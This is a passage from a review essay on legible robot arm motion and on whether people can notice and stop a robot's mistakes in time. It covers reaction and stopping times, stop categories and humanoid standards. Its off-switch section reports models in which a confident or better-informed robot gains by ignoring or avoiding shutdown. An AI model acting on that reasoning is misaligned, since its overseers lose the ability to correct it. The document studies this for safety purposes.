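A slower robot might still speed up the team if the person can start their part of the work sooner. Dragan, Bauman and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of Robot Motion on Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with 18 people in a mock tea shop. For each order, a two-armed robot fetched a coloured cup while the participant worked out from the arm's motion which cup it was fetching and gathered the ingredients for that colour.

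Each round had four orders. Participants could deduce the second and fourth cups by elimination, and the first cup stood well apart from the alternative. Only the third order was ambiguous, with two possible cups close together and further from the robot. Every participant did one round each with functional, predictable and legible motion.

On the ambiguous order, participants identified the cup 33% sooner with legible motion than with predictable motion, and 17 of the 18 were faster. On the first order there was no difference. Even on the ambiguous order, legible motion did not significantly reduce the total time until the last ingredient reached the tray (p = 0.27), although the time was lower for 15 people. In the videos, some participants inferred the right cup early, started gathering ingredients, and then looked back at the robot to check. Checking slowed the tea orders, but it is useful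 when the aim is to catch the robot's mistakes.

The experiment favored legible motion because the researchers gave all the movements the same duration, so the robot lost no time by taking a longer path. The robot was slower than the participants, and an order couldn't go out until its cup arrived. Faster inference shortens a job only when the person's part is holding it up.

Functional motion did much worse than predictable or legible motion on both coordination time and total time. The functional planner built its paths from random samples, and the researchers picked the least legible of a small set, so they tested functional motion near its worst. Even so, the improvement from functional to predictable motion was larger than the one from predictable to legible. If a household robot's arm wanders on its way to a cup, the wandering is the first thing to fix.

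Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues, in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*, also found that legible motion improved people's impressions more than their speed. In their study, 18 students watched a robot empty a cup into one of two bins and then had to use the same bin. They rated the robot as more capable and the teamwork as more fluent when it moved legibly. Of the 14 who thought one of the robot's four programs was clearly the best, 11 chose one with legible motion. But when the robot moved legibly, the students started towards the correct bin only marginally sooner, and the time from then until they began to pour did not change significantly. The legible movements took 60.5 seconds and the predictable ones 62.0, so legibility did not slow the robot down in this study either.

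Neither experiment shows whether a team can make up the time lost to a real delay. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, the physical robot arm did take longer routes, and the whole task took 12% longer.

### Why helpful motion seems predictable

Dragan and colleagues also asked the tea-shop participants to rate how predictable and how legible each kind of motion was. Participants tended to rate the legible reach higher on both, although the researchers had expected the direct reach to be rated more predictable. The two ratings had a correlation of 0.91. Some participants called the legible reach direct or efficient, while others called the direct reach inefficient and misremembered it as starting towards the wrong cup.

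The correlation overstates how closely people linked the two properties. It covers all three kinds of motion, and functional motion scored far below the others on both scales. That gap would produce a strong correlation even if people could easily tell the other two apart. The misremembered reach is stronger evidence that people linked the two properties.

The researchers suspected that people were rationalising, meaning that once a movement had helped them, they believed they would have expected it. They tested this online with 16 people who had no cup to identify. These participants first imagined how the robot would reach, then watched both movements and chose the one closer to what they had imagined. They chose the predictable movement about 70% of the time, which supports this explanation. However, they also watched a video instead of working beside the robot, which may have affected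 their choices.

If people do rationalise in this way, asking them afterwards whether a robot was predictable will partly measure whether it was useful. Researchers need to record what people expect before the robot moves, as Dragan and Srinivasa did when they had participants draw the path. How unexpected a legible motion seems may also depend on who is watching. Someone who needs to know the goal may soon accept a bent reach as natural, but a supervisor who asked for the mug and assumes the robot is fetching it is more like the online participants and may keep finding the bend odd.

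### When a straight reach is just as clear

Some experiments have found no advantage in exaggeration. In *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, Zhao, Shome and colleagues seated 30 people in front of a real Baxter, a two-armed industrial robot. The robot could reach ten of the 15 cups lined up on a table. As an arm moved, participants turned a pointer towards the cup they thought it was heading for. Each person watched 150 eight-second reaches.

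The robot used five kinds of path. People settled on the right cup soonest when the hand moved in a straight line while pointing at the cup. An exaggerated curve with the hand pointing at the cup came second. People took longer to interpret a straight path when the hand pointed down at the table instead of at the cup, so the hand's direction gave them information that the path's shape did not. The path that changed the joint angles least was generally the worst, especially early in the reach, and often overshot the cup before coming back.

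Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference from earlier work to the number of cups. Bending away from one of two objects leaves only the other as the target, but in a row, bending away from one neighbour leads towards the next. This agrees with Dragan and Srinivasa's own model, in which the straight path to a target with objects on both sides is the most legible. Zhao and colleagues used a fixed style of curve and did not calculate the best path for each cup, so their result is stronger evidence against curving every reach than against curving a path when a calculation shows that it would help. However, kitchens are often more like a row of cups than a table with two objects.

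The results of Kebüde and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the theory, because their study used only two objects. They filmed people, built the cues they identified into a simulated arm, and showed 30 people videos of it reaching. Each score was the fraction of the video that had played when the viewer guessed correctly, with wrong guesses counting as 1, so lower was better. An ordinary reach averaged 0.53 and an exaggerated one 0.63, which means bending the path made people slower or less accurate. Taking longer and changing the grasp helped, and together lowered the score to 0.46. Also exaggerating the path and opening the hand earlier gave the best score, 0.44.

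Kebüde and colleagues suspect the video was partly to blame, since it showed the arm from a single viewpoint with little sense of depth. They also always exaggerated the motion in the same way, sideways and away from the other object. Because the score is a fraction of the movement, a slower reach can score better even if people take just as many seconds to decide. A supervisor would still benefit, since more of the reach would remain when they recognised the goal.

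Bodden, Rakita and colleagues (2016) compared several of these methods in *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* and found that the best one depended on the arm's design and the measure of success. Kebüde and colleagues summarise the same study as showing that simple, straight movements can be as expressive as exaggerated ones, depending on how humanlike the robot is. An engineer therefore can't assume that a bend that works on one robot will work on another.

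### When to take the direct path

The direct path is the better choice when bending it would give the observer no new information. This is clearest when the candidate goals are far apart, as with the well-separated cups in the tea shop, where legible motion gave no advantage. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* describes an earlier navigation planner that replans at every step, giving legibility more weight when the situation is ambiguous and efficiency more weight otherwise.

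A direct path also makes sense when the person already knows the goal. Dragan and colleagues recommend predictable motion for people who work close to a robot but don't need to coordinate with it, since surprising movements could make them uncomfortable. Knowing the goal is a weaker reason for a direct path in oversight than in teamwork. A supervisor who asked for the mug knows what the robot should be reaching for, but is watching to check whether the robot is actually doing so.

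Repetition can make up for some lack of clarity. Dragan and colleagues suggest that even functional motion may be enough for repetitive factory work that needs neither coordination nor closeness. Zhao and colleagues showed participants the same 50 recorded reaches three times. With practice, participants improved most at reading the least legible type of path, but they still read it less well than the straight, pointing reach. A household robot that plans each movement from scratch would give people less chance to learn.

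The direct path can also make a robot's destination clear when people need to know something else. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway two metres wide while a robot came the other way. The efficient route to one end of a hallway leads away from the other, so the most predictable path is also the most legible one if the goal is the destination. Legibility of this kind doesn't reduce efficiency, but the people in the hallway needed to know which side the robot would pass on. They rated a controller that signalled its destination at 4.6 out of 9 for competence, against about 5.7 for two controllers that signalled a passing side and adapted it to the person. They also changed speed more abruptly around the destination-signalling controller. Goyal and colleagues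 tuned each controller separately, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, the benefit of signalling a side seems to have justified moving off the shortest route here.

### Trading clarity for extra steps

A robot doing a chore with several steps faces the same trade-off when it chooses its actions. If an observer can't tell whether it is making tea or coffee, the robot can fetch the teabag before the mug to show that it is making tea. This doesn't lengthen the plan if both orders take the same number of steps. Otherwise the robot has to add steps to make its goal clear.

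Persiani and Hellström, in *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, measured the cost of this using PDDL, a standard language for describing which actions are possible and what each one changes. Their method has an ordinary planner produce up to 200 different plans for the true goal. A simulated observer then examines each plan one action at a time. For every candidate goal, it compares the shortest possible plan with the shortest plan that includes the actions seen so far, and it favours goals for which those actions waste little effort. Finally, the method selects the plan with the highest value of

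legibility − γ × plan length

The number γ sets a fixed penalty for each extra step, whereas the trust region limits the total. Persiani and Hellström tried the method on nine standard planning domains, with ten problems in each and four candidate goals per problem. The table shows results for five of the domains, as multiples of the shortest plan's values, when the observer recognises every action.

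| Domain | Legibility, γ = 0 | Plan length, γ = 0 | Legibility, γ = 0.01 | Plan length, γ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Campus | 1.32 | 1.10 | 1.26 | 1.10 |
| Kitchen | 1.43 | 1.26 | 1.16 | 1.11 |
| Logistics | 3.08 | 3.21 | 1.43 | 1.17 |
| Blocks | 2.44 | 6.24 | 1.24 | 2.54 |
| Grid | 1.03 | 1.35 | 1.00 | 1.22 |

The legibility gained by lengthening a plan varies greatly between domains. In the campus problems, a plan 10% longer was about 30% more legible, while in the grid problems a plan 35% longer was barely more legible. A small penalty on length kept nearly all of the legibility gain in the campus domain and removed most of the unnecessary length in logistics. Raising the penalty weight γ to 0.1 made the plans almost as short as possible but eliminated almost all of the gain in legibility.

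Without a penalty on length, considering more plans added much more length than legibility. When the planner considered 200 plans instead of 100, average legibility across the domains rose from 1.43 to 1.54 times that of the shortest plan, while average length rose from 1.47 to 2.09 times. Persiani and Hellström found that in some domains, including blocks and logistics, a plan could keep raising its score by repeating loops of actions, much as an arm can by swinging ever further out to the side. No people judged these plans, but the reactions to the dot at β = 320 suggest that someone watching a robot take six times as many steps as it needed would doubt that it was pursuing any of the candidate goals.

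## How much warning a person needs to stop a robot

A legible reach helps a supervisor stop a mistake only if it leaves them enough time to decide, get a hand to the control and wait for the robot to halt.

### The time left in the kitchen

Suppose the arm has mistaken the medicine bottle for the mug and is reaching for it at 25 cm/s. The supervisor will act once they think it 80% likely that the bottle is the goal. Under the observer model, with the same assumed values as before and both objects equally likely at the start, a supervisor watching a straight reach gets to 80% when the gripper is 12.3 cm from the bottle, which leaves 0.49 seconds before contact. If the reach bends away from the mug, the supervisor gets to 80% with 29.7 cm of path left, or 1.19 seconds. Both figures treat the bottle as a point, and contact with a bottle 6 cm wide would come about a tenth of a second sooner.

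A supervisor who trusts the robot gets much less time. Someone who starts out 90% sure that the arm will fetch the mug becomes 80% sure that it is heading for the medicine bottle with only 0.12 seconds left on the straight path and 0.19 on the bent one, which is too late in both cases. They would do better to stop the arm once they see a 25% chance that it is heading for the bottle, which would leave 0.6 seconds on the straight path and 1.3 on the bent one.

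A person who stops the robot on suspicion will also stop more good reaches. Helander, Karwan and Etherton (1987), in *A Model of Human Reaction Time to Dangerous Robot Arm Movements*, describe this choice with signal detection theory. The person sets a threshold for stopping the robot, and a higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers. The best threshold depends on how often the robot errs and how serious each kind of mistake is. They warn that pressure to "keep the line moving" can make factory workers set the threshold too high. A household robot that takes a minute to restart after every stop could have the same effect.

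### How quickly people react

Helander and colleagues divide a person's delay into perceiving the movement, deciding, and moving a hand to the button. Perceiving typically takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. For the hand movement they use Fitts' law, a standard formula for aimed movements:

time = I × log₂(D/S + 0.5)

D is the distance from hand to button, S is the size of the button, and I is a constant of about 70 to 120 milliseconds. A 3 cm button 30 cm away therefore takes between 0.24 and 0.41 seconds to hit. The formula doesn't cover crossing the room to a button or finding a phone and opening an app, either of which would use up all the available time.

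Their own pilot experiment measured the three parts together. Nine men watched a robot arm move back and forth to a target position 20 to 30 times, and hit a palm-sized button if it went too far, which it did at three random times. At 25 cm/s they took 0.31 seconds on average, compared with 0.40 seconds at 15 cm/s and about 0.25 at 45 cm/s, presumably because a faster overrun is easier to see. The men had practised, knew what kind of error to expect and had nothing else to do, so 0.31 seconds is close to the best a supervisor could manage at 25 cm/s.

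People were slower in an earlier experiment by Sugimoto and colleagues, which the same paper describes. Participants pressed a button that should have made a robot rise, but it moved towards them instead. They took an average of 0.53 seconds to press stop. Adding two standard deviations, a common allowance for slow reactions, gives 1.42 seconds.

With a stop button already in hand, a supervisor would spend most of the delay noticing the problem and deciding to act, rather than moving the hand. Collins (1989), in *Experimental Evaluation of Emergency Stop Buttons on Hand-Held Teach Pendants*, timed the hand movement separately with 12 men, each holding the kind of control unit that technicians use to program industrial robots. They rested three fingers on a touch pad, let go when the robot moved erratically, and pressed a stop button on the same unit. Moving from the pad to the button took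 0.11 to 0.17 seconds on average, depending on the button's size and position, and was quickest with large buttons on the front.

*A study of human performance* (Beauchamp, 1989) found that a robot travelled further before people reacted when the light was very dim, when the unexpected motion began at the edge of their vision, or when they were busy with a demanding task. The light level made no difference above 100 lux, which is dimmer than most kitchens with the lights on.

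In all these experiments, the robot did something plainly out of place. People's timing may vary much more when the robot reaches smoothly for the wrong object, because the movement itself looks normal. In *Modeling Human Response to Robot Errors for Timely Error Detection* (2022), five people watched a robot make errors while a camera recorded their faces. On average their expressions changed just as the error began, but the standard deviation was 2.21 seconds, so some reactions came well before the error and others well after it. A program that tried to detect errors from their faces was about six seconds late, which is far too slow to replace a stop button.

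### Adding the machine's delay

Manufacturers publish stopping times for their robot arms. Epson's *Stopping Time and Stopping Distance When Safeguard is Open* lists them for 33%, 66% and 100% of the robot's maximum speed, load and reach, with one joint moving at a time. An arm reaching across a kitchen counter moves several joints at once, so these figures are only a rough guide to how long it will take to stop.

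How an arm stops also affects how long it takes to stop. *Vision-Based Safety System for Barrierless Human-Robot Collaboration* (2022) used 0.4 seconds as its reference for halting an industrial arm by cutting its power. Its own system kept the power on and made the motors hold the arm in position. This stopped the arm in less than 0.09 seconds on average, measured from when the system reported a person in the danger zone.

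Adding these delays to the human reaction times gives a rough total for the kitchen, because the measurements come from different robots and the 0.31-second figure may already include part of the machine's delay.

| Supervisor | Time to press the button | Total with motors holding the arm | Total with power disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepared, hand near the button | 0.31 s | 0.40 s | 0.71 s |
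| Surprised, average | 0.53 s | 0.62 s | 0.93 s |
| Surprised, slow | 1.42 s | 1.51 s | 1.82 s |

The straight reach leaves 0.49 seconds, which is enough only for the prepared supervisor, and only if the arm stops quickly. The bent reach leaves 1.19 seconds, which is also enough for the average surprised supervisor, with either kind of stop. The slow supervisor fails on both paths. So legible motion could give a fairly ordinary person enough time to stop the robot, provided they are watching, have a button within reach and did not start out convinced that the robot was right.

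### Slowing down instead

Halving the speed to 12.5 cm/s doubles the time left, to 0.98 seconds on the straight reach and 2.37 seconds on the bent one. The average surprised supervisor would then have just enough time to stop a straight reach, even by disconnecting the power, and the slow supervisor could stop a bent reach. People react a little later to slower arms, but in the pilot experiment the difference between 25 and 15 cm/s was only 0.09 seconds.

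The bend adds 0.7 seconds of warning and lengthens the reach by less than 0.1 seconds, whereas halving the speed of a straight reach adds only 0.5 seconds of warning and lengthens it by two seconds. A robot could also follow the straight path and slow to about 10 cm/s for only the last 12.3 cm, which would give the same 1.2 seconds of warning as the bend but add 0.7 seconds to the reach.

Slowing the robot down doesn't depend on a theory of what the observer expects. It helps when there are too many objects for a bend in the arm's path to show which one it is reaching for, and when the arm has the right goal but is about to knock something over. It may also make people less likely to startle. In *Expectable Motion Unit*, Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021) measured how often 29 people made involuntary startled movements at different robot speeds and distances. They then built a controller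 that slows the robot when such movements become too likely, and it prevented them in five of six test cases.

The 25 cm/s in the kitchen example comes from an American standard of the 1980s, which set it as the limit for robots moving at "slow speed" near people. Helander and colleagues call it arbitrary. The Japanese limit was 14 cm/s, which they trace to Sugimoto's experiment. At that speed a robot moves about 20 cm in 1.42 seconds, and a worker programming it would probably keep their face at least that far away. At 25 cm/s it would move about 35 cm in the same time. Beauchamp recommended 17 cm/s for work near robots that lack a switch the operator must hold down.

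### Three kinds of stop

Engineers sort stops into three categories by what happens to the power:

- A category 0 stop removes power at once.
- A category 1 stop brings the machine to a controlled halt and then removes power.
- A category 2 stop brings it to a controlled halt and leaves the power on.

Control Design's *How machines stop in emergency situations* gives the example of a mill that holds metal sheet under high tension. If the power were cut right away, the sheet would stay under tension and could break, so a category 1 stop lowers the tension before cutting the power. If there is a fire, the mill needs a category 0 stop.

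On arms made by Universal Robots, the red emergency button triggers a category 1 stop, which the company says should not be used routinely. Sensors such as light curtains usually trigger a category 2 stop, after which the robot can resume automatically. Someone supervising a kitchen arm would often want something between the two, so that they could halt a reach they are unsure about with one press, look, and let it continue if it was fine. If every stop means a restart, they will hesitate to press the button.

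### Why cutting the power can hurt someone

A robot arm bolted to a counter is generally safe once its brakes are on and its power is off. A standing humanoid isn't, because it has to keep adjusting its joints to stay upright. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), written for a study group of the engineering association IEEE, reports that even a humanoid with every joint locked may topple. The models surveyed average 163 cm in height and 66 kg in weight. If one collapsed, it could trap a pet, a toddler or an elderly person underneath.

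A moving humanoid may have to take another step or swing an arm before it can stand still, and those movements can be dangerous. This conflicts with the usual requirement that stopping a machine must not create new hazards. As an illustration rather than a rule, Prather and Keller suggest that when someone comes within a distance equal to the robot's height, the robot could plant both feet and stay practically motionless, in a pose from which it would fall away from the person if it lost power. In a small kitchen, the supervisor would nearly always be within that distance.

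According to Mint, the German company Neura Robotics designed its 80 kg humanoid to try to regain its balance after a fault and, if it can't, to collapse onto itself. Dexmate, an American company, avoids the problem by putting its robots on wheeled bases with the battery low down. Wheels seem the simpler solution for a household that mainly needs a robot to fetch and carry things.

### Where the standards stand

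No published international standard properly covers a self-balancing robot in a home. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright. It had reached the committee draft stage by June 2026, and Mint reports that ISO expects to publish it by mid-2028. The draft applies only to industrial workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It explicitly leaves out household robots and robots whose speed and direction a human operator fully controls.

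For robots outside industry, the draft cites ISO 13482, the 2014 safety standard for personal care robots. Prather and Keller note that under this standard designers should minimise the risk of falling over, but the only tests it refers them to are stability tests for wheelchairs. ISO has prepared a second edition that covers service robots in personal and commercial use and includes more on physical contact and the reliability of safety functions. ISO registered the final draft for formal approval in July 2025, and it was still in the approval phase in June 2026.

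Factory arms have better safety standards than humanoids. The Robot Report describes a revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, that took nearly eight years and now includes the rules for robots that share a workspace with people. Those rules are still written for robots whose base stays put. Prather and Keller add that nobody has published a standard test of how well a humanoid keeps its balance, so a manufacturer could not easily prove that its robot stops safely even if a rule required it.

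Governments may regulate other aspects of humanoids first. In December 2026, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for them that would let users switch off a robot's emotional mode with one touch, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The report mentions no one-touch way to stop the robot's arms.

### Stops that need no judgement

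Many of these rules concern automatic protective stops, in which the robot halts or backs away when a scanner detects a person too close to the arm or a sensor registers a collision. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), an arm with touch-sensitive skin took at most 0.29 seconds to react to a collision. That is about as fast as the prepared men with the palm button, and fatigue and distraction don't affect the skin.

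Such a system works without information about the robot's goal, which makes it reliable but limits what it can prevent. A scanner or touch sensor won't stop an arm that picks up the medicine bottle without coming near anyone. A person can object to the goal itself, but only after working out what it is.

Automatic stops can also make a robot's behavior harder to interpret. In *But Where Are You Going?!*, Fraune and Knepper studied people working near mobile robots in Amazon warehouses. They note that a triggered safety system typically overrides any considerate motion the planner had prepared. When one robot stopped abruptly for no apparent reason, a worker concluded that it had good brakes and could probably stop for a person, despite having no information about whether it could detect people.

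During early testing of Amazon's Proteus robots, each robot had two human chaperones ready to stop it if it did something unexpected. *Somatic Safety* (2025), a study of dancers working with robot arms, likewise gave the stop button to a person with no other job, though few households could spare anyone for this. One operator watched intently with her hand over the button and pressed it when the arm came close to a dancer's thigh. She apologized, and an onlooker said it had been very close. Even with this much attention, one participant said it was really hard to foresee what the robot might do, and the group discussed whether an expert in robots or in dance should hold the button.

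### Why a robot would let itself be stopped

On an ordinary robot arm, a well-designed emergency button works whatever the robot's software is doing. The draft American standard that Collins cites required a hardware stop function for this reason. A humanoid can't rely on hardware alone, because its software has to keep it balanced while it stops. A spoken "stop" also has to pass through software, so whether the robot complies depends partly on what its software is optimised to do.

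Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse when a robot that tries to maximise value for a person has a reason to let that person switch it off. The robot has three options. It can act at once and bypass the person, it can propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off. The action is worth U to the person, and being switched off is worth 0. The robot doesn't know U exactly. What it gains by waiting, compared with the better of the other two options, is

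gain = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where E means the expected value and π(U) is the probability that the person allows an action worth U.

Suppose a robot's action has a 0.8 probability of fetching the mug, which is worth +10, and a 0.2 probability of taking the medicine, which is worth −30. If the robot acts at once, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. If it waits and the person stops every bad action and no good ones, the expected value is 8. If the person stops only half of the bad actions, it is 8 − 3 = 5. Waiting is still better than acting at once, but it adds 3 instead of 6.

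Legible motion can raise the fraction of bad actions that the person stops. In the game the robot waits for an answer, but a reaching arm keeps moving, so the person can object only until contact. The average surprised supervisor in the table would stop the bent reach for the medicine before contact but not the straight one. With the same values, stopping becomes worthwhile once the chance of a −30 outcome exceeds 25%, which justifies the one-in-four threshold used earlier.

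False alarms reduce the value of waiting. If the person catches half of the bad actions but also stops more than 37.5% of the good ones, the robot does better by ignoring the person. If a robot's path is so exaggerated that people think it has broken down, they might stop it needlessly, which would weaken its reason to defer to them.

The robot's own confidence matters even more. An arm that has mistaken the bottle for the mug may be 99% sure that it is right. It then estimates that acting is worth 9.6 and waiting for a perfect supervisor is worth 9.9. The 0.3 gain from waiting disappears if the person wrongly stops just over 3% of good actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that should not offer a big red off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. A robot would reason the same way if it wrongly thought its supervisor knew no more than a toddler.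 Bending its path would show the supervisor where the robot was going but would not give the robot any more reason to stop.

Making the robot less certain helps only up to a point, since a robot with no idea what people value can't choose useful actions. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that learns a person's preferences from what they communicate, and reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that when people make mistakes, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain about their preferences, though uncertainty alone doesn't guarantee that it will.

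The original game also assumes that the person knows what the action is worth. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption and find that a robot can sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown, even when the person is perfectly rational, because it has information the person lacks. For example, a robot might know that someone had refilled the medicine bottle with sugar. In their model, better communication never lowers the expected value, but a limited channel can make the robot defer less often. Legible motion is a very limited channel, since it can show that the arm is going for the bottle but not why.

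## Whether people intervene better when motion is legible

In the kitchen example, bending the reach gives the supervisor an extra 0.7 seconds to stop a mistake, but people may not use that time. The most direct test so far found no evidence that legible motion made people correct a robot earlier or more accurately.

### Sixty people correcting a robot arm

In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 60 people at Yale University supervise a robot arm that put coloured shapes into holes of the matching colour. Each person watched 64 attempts and could push the arm towards the right hole whenever they thought it was going wrong. When they let go, the arm planned a new path to the nearest hole. The researchers told participants that the robot was learning from their corrections and that successful trials would earn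 them a bonus. In fact, the robot followed a fixed script, and everyone got the full bonus.

Half the participants supervised a strong robot, set to succeed in 75% of trials, and the other half supervised a weak one, set to succeed in 25%. In half of the planned failures, the arm headed for a hole of the wrong colour, and in the rest it headed for a spot near the correct hole.

Each participant also saw only one style of motion. Predictable motion took an efficient path, and legible motion took a path with a high score on Dragan and Srinivasa's measure. Illegible motion started towards holes that the robot was not going to use.

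The researchers expected people to correct the robot sooner when its motion was legible. The table shows when people first corrected the robot in a trial.

| Robot and motion | Average time before correction | Share of planned path left |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, legible | 13.6 s | 16.1% |
| Strong, predictable | 13.5 s | 14.2% |
| Weak, legible | 14.8 s | 4.4% |
| Weak, predictable | 14.3 s | 4.6% |

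In all four groups, people waited until the movement was nearly over to intervene. Legible motion did not make them intervene sooner. With the weak robot, they took half a second longer when motion was legible, but the share of the path left was almost the same, so the delay may be due to legible paths being longer.

The robot's competence made more difference. People corrected the strong robot about a second sooner than the weak one, although the researchers had predicted that trust would slow them down. Wang and colleagues suggest that people expected more of the strong robot and reacted to any sign of trouble, while they gave the weak one the benefit of the doubt.

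### How many mistakes people missed

Legible motion also had no significant effect on how accurately people judged whether the robot would succeed. Competency had a significant effect, but there is a problem with the published figures.

According to the paper, people failed to correct 11.3% of the weak robot's mistakes and 2.8% of the strong robot's. They needlessly corrected 2.0% of the weak robot's successes and 9.8% of the strong robot's. These percentages don't match the number of corrections in the paper's appendix. The weak robot was set to fail in 1,440 of its 1,920 trials. If people had missed 11.3% of those failures and needlessly corrected 2.0% of the 480 successes, they would have made about 1,290 corrections, but the appendix lists 1,411. For the strong robot, the percentages imply about 610 corrections, but the appendix lists 539.

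The counts fit much better if the paper swapped the labels on its error rates by mistake. In that case, 11.3% and 2.8% of uncorrected trials were failures, and 2.0% and 9.8% of corrections were needless. The table compares the two readings.

| | Weak robot | Strong robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes not corrected, as published | 11.3% | 2.8% |
| Mistakes not corrected, labels swapped | 4.1% | 7.1% |
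| Successes needlessly corrected, as published | 2.0% | 9.8% |
| Successes needlessly corrected, labels swapped | about 6% | about 6% |

With the labels swapped, people missed a larger share of the strong robot's mistakes, as the researchers had originally predicted. This would be the more worrying result for oversight, because people will presumably trust household robots more as the robots improve. However, the gap is no longer significant without the first four trials, so it may only have reflected people getting used to the robot.

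Wang and colleagues suggest considering whether a robot should occasionally make deliberate, low-stakes mistakes, so that people make fewer needless corrections. This advice depends on the correct reading, because there would be no reason for such mistakes if people needlessly corrected both robots equally often.

The finding about legibility is the same under either interpretation, but it is weak evidence that legible motion doesn't help. With only ten people in each of the six conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The timing analysis also treated about 1,950 corrections as independent, although each person made about 32 on average, which makes the differences in timing look more certain than they are.

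The only apparent effect of legibility was on the quality of corrections. People who pushed harder generally placed the shape slightly more precisely, but when the weak robot moved legibly, this correlation was almost zero (0.01, compared with 0.18 when it moved predictably). Of eleven comparisons, only this one was significant (p = 0.0075), and it would not remain so after a standard adjustment for the number of comparisons.

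Wang and colleagues returned to this experiment in their 2026 paper on correction timing, with data from 120 people. Only 6.5% of first corrections came before the arm had covered 70% of its path. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would step in, then removed one feature of the motion at a time to see which mattered. Predictions of later corrections got worse without the measure of path efficiency, and some also got worse without measures of whether the arm was heading towards the correct goal. The researchers do not single out the legibility score as useful, but it and the efficiency measure are both calculated from path lengths, so the model may have needed only one of them.

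### Sharing control with a robot

Legible motion did change people's behaviour in *Legible Shared Autonomy*, which studied a system intended for people with motor impairments. The user steers a robot arm with a game controller while the robot estimates which object they want and helps move the arm towards it. If the estimate is wrong, the user has to notice and steer against the robot.

The usual legibility score covers a whole path, but here the user may change direction at any moment. The researchers therefore scored each small movement separately:

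legibility of a movement = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most similar other goal)

Each P is the probability that a person heading for that goal would make the movement. It is higher for movements that get closer to the goal with little effort. At every step, the robot chooses the movement with the best weighted sum of this score and closeness to the inferred goal.

In the kitchen, moving the gripper 1 cm straight towards the mug also brings it 0.98 cm closer to the medicine bottle, so the movement gives an observer almost no information about the goal. If the gripper instead moves 1 cm at 30 degrees to the right of straight ahead, it gets 0.91 cm closer to the mug and 0.81 cm closer to the bottle. It makes 9% less progress towards the mug, but the difference between its progress towards the mug and towards the bottle is five times as large.

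In the simulation, participants correctly named the robot's inferred goal 54% of the time with ordinary help and at least 96% of the time with legible help. The share who said the robot had understood them rose from 38% with ordinary help to 96% and 99% at the two levels of legibility. Both legible versions also led people to steer less.

The researchers then had 15 people steer a real arm, moving at no more than 5 cm/s, towards one of two boxes 8 cm apart. With legible help, participants used 27% less control effort, measured by how far they pushed the stick, but took 12% longer to finish the task. Their average rating of how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.1 to 8.3 out of 10. For safety reasons, the researchers did not pause the real arm to ask participants about its goal, so the evidence that people understood the arm better comes from their ratings and control effort.

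Steering less is a good sign only if the robot has the right goal. In the simulation's legible conditions, nearly everyone identified the robot's goal correctly and said it had understood them, so the robot can't have been wrong often. The study did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong, the case that matters most for oversight. *Legible Shared Autonomy* acknowledges this gap and warns that forceful, legible help could make a mistaken belief both more obvious and harder to ignore.

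The way the system divides control makes this a real concern. The user's share falls from 60% to as little as 20% as the robot becomes more confident and gets closer to its inferred goal. At 20%, a user who pushed the stick fully in the opposite direction would only slow the arm to 60% of its speed. The user would know exactly where the arm was going but could not turn it around until the robot's estimate changed.

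### Knowing the goal and deciding to act

The two studies may disagree because participants in the simulation had to name the robot's goal, while those at Yale had to decide that the robot was wrong and then push it. People can know where an arm is heading and still wait to see what it does before pushing it.

Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Mirror Eyes* that people intervened better when the robot's target was clearer. They asked 33 people to tell a robot which object to put on which plate, and to say "stop" if it made a mistake. The robot turned its head and on-screen eyes towards whatever it was about to use. In one condition, the eyes also displayed a picture of that object or plate, which made the target clearer without changing the arm's path.

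With the pictures, people stopped mistakes after 9.47 seconds on average, compared with 10.32 seconds without them. The improvement could have been much larger, because the robot looked at the wrong plate well before its arm moved there. A few people stopped it about ten seconds earlier than they could have without the pictures. Most of the others seemed to notice the wrong plate early too, but waited until the arm's movement confirmed it. Krüger and colleagues point out that a robot might look at something for many reasons, such as scanning the table. They expect more people to stop the robot early once they are used to it.

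Waiting can also be sensible because robots sometimes recover. *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), an online study with 326 participants, included robots that made a mistake and then succeeded, such as one that first grabbed a stapler instead of a water bottle. Stopping the robot at that point would prevent it from correcting itself. In the Yale study, people had little reason to hurry because they could still save a trial by pushing the arm over the right hole at the last moment, whereas someone guarding a medicine bottle might act sooner.

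People often step in for reasons unrelated to the robot's goal. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people supervised simulated robots learning three tasks, and tended to take over when the robot stopped making progress. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) found much the same with robots exploring an area. Novices waited for clear signs such as the robot stopping, and one participant gave it a set time to recover. A smooth reach for the wrong object gives no such sign, so people who rely on stalls to spot trouble would miss it.

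The layouts may also explain some of the difference. The shared-control study deliberately put two objects in almost the same direction, so ordinary motion gave very little indication of which one the robot was reaching for. The Yale robot chose among four holes on a board, and its ordinary paths may already have been clearer. The real arm in the shared-control study was also very slow, which gave people several seconds to respond.

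### Which mistakes legible motion reveals

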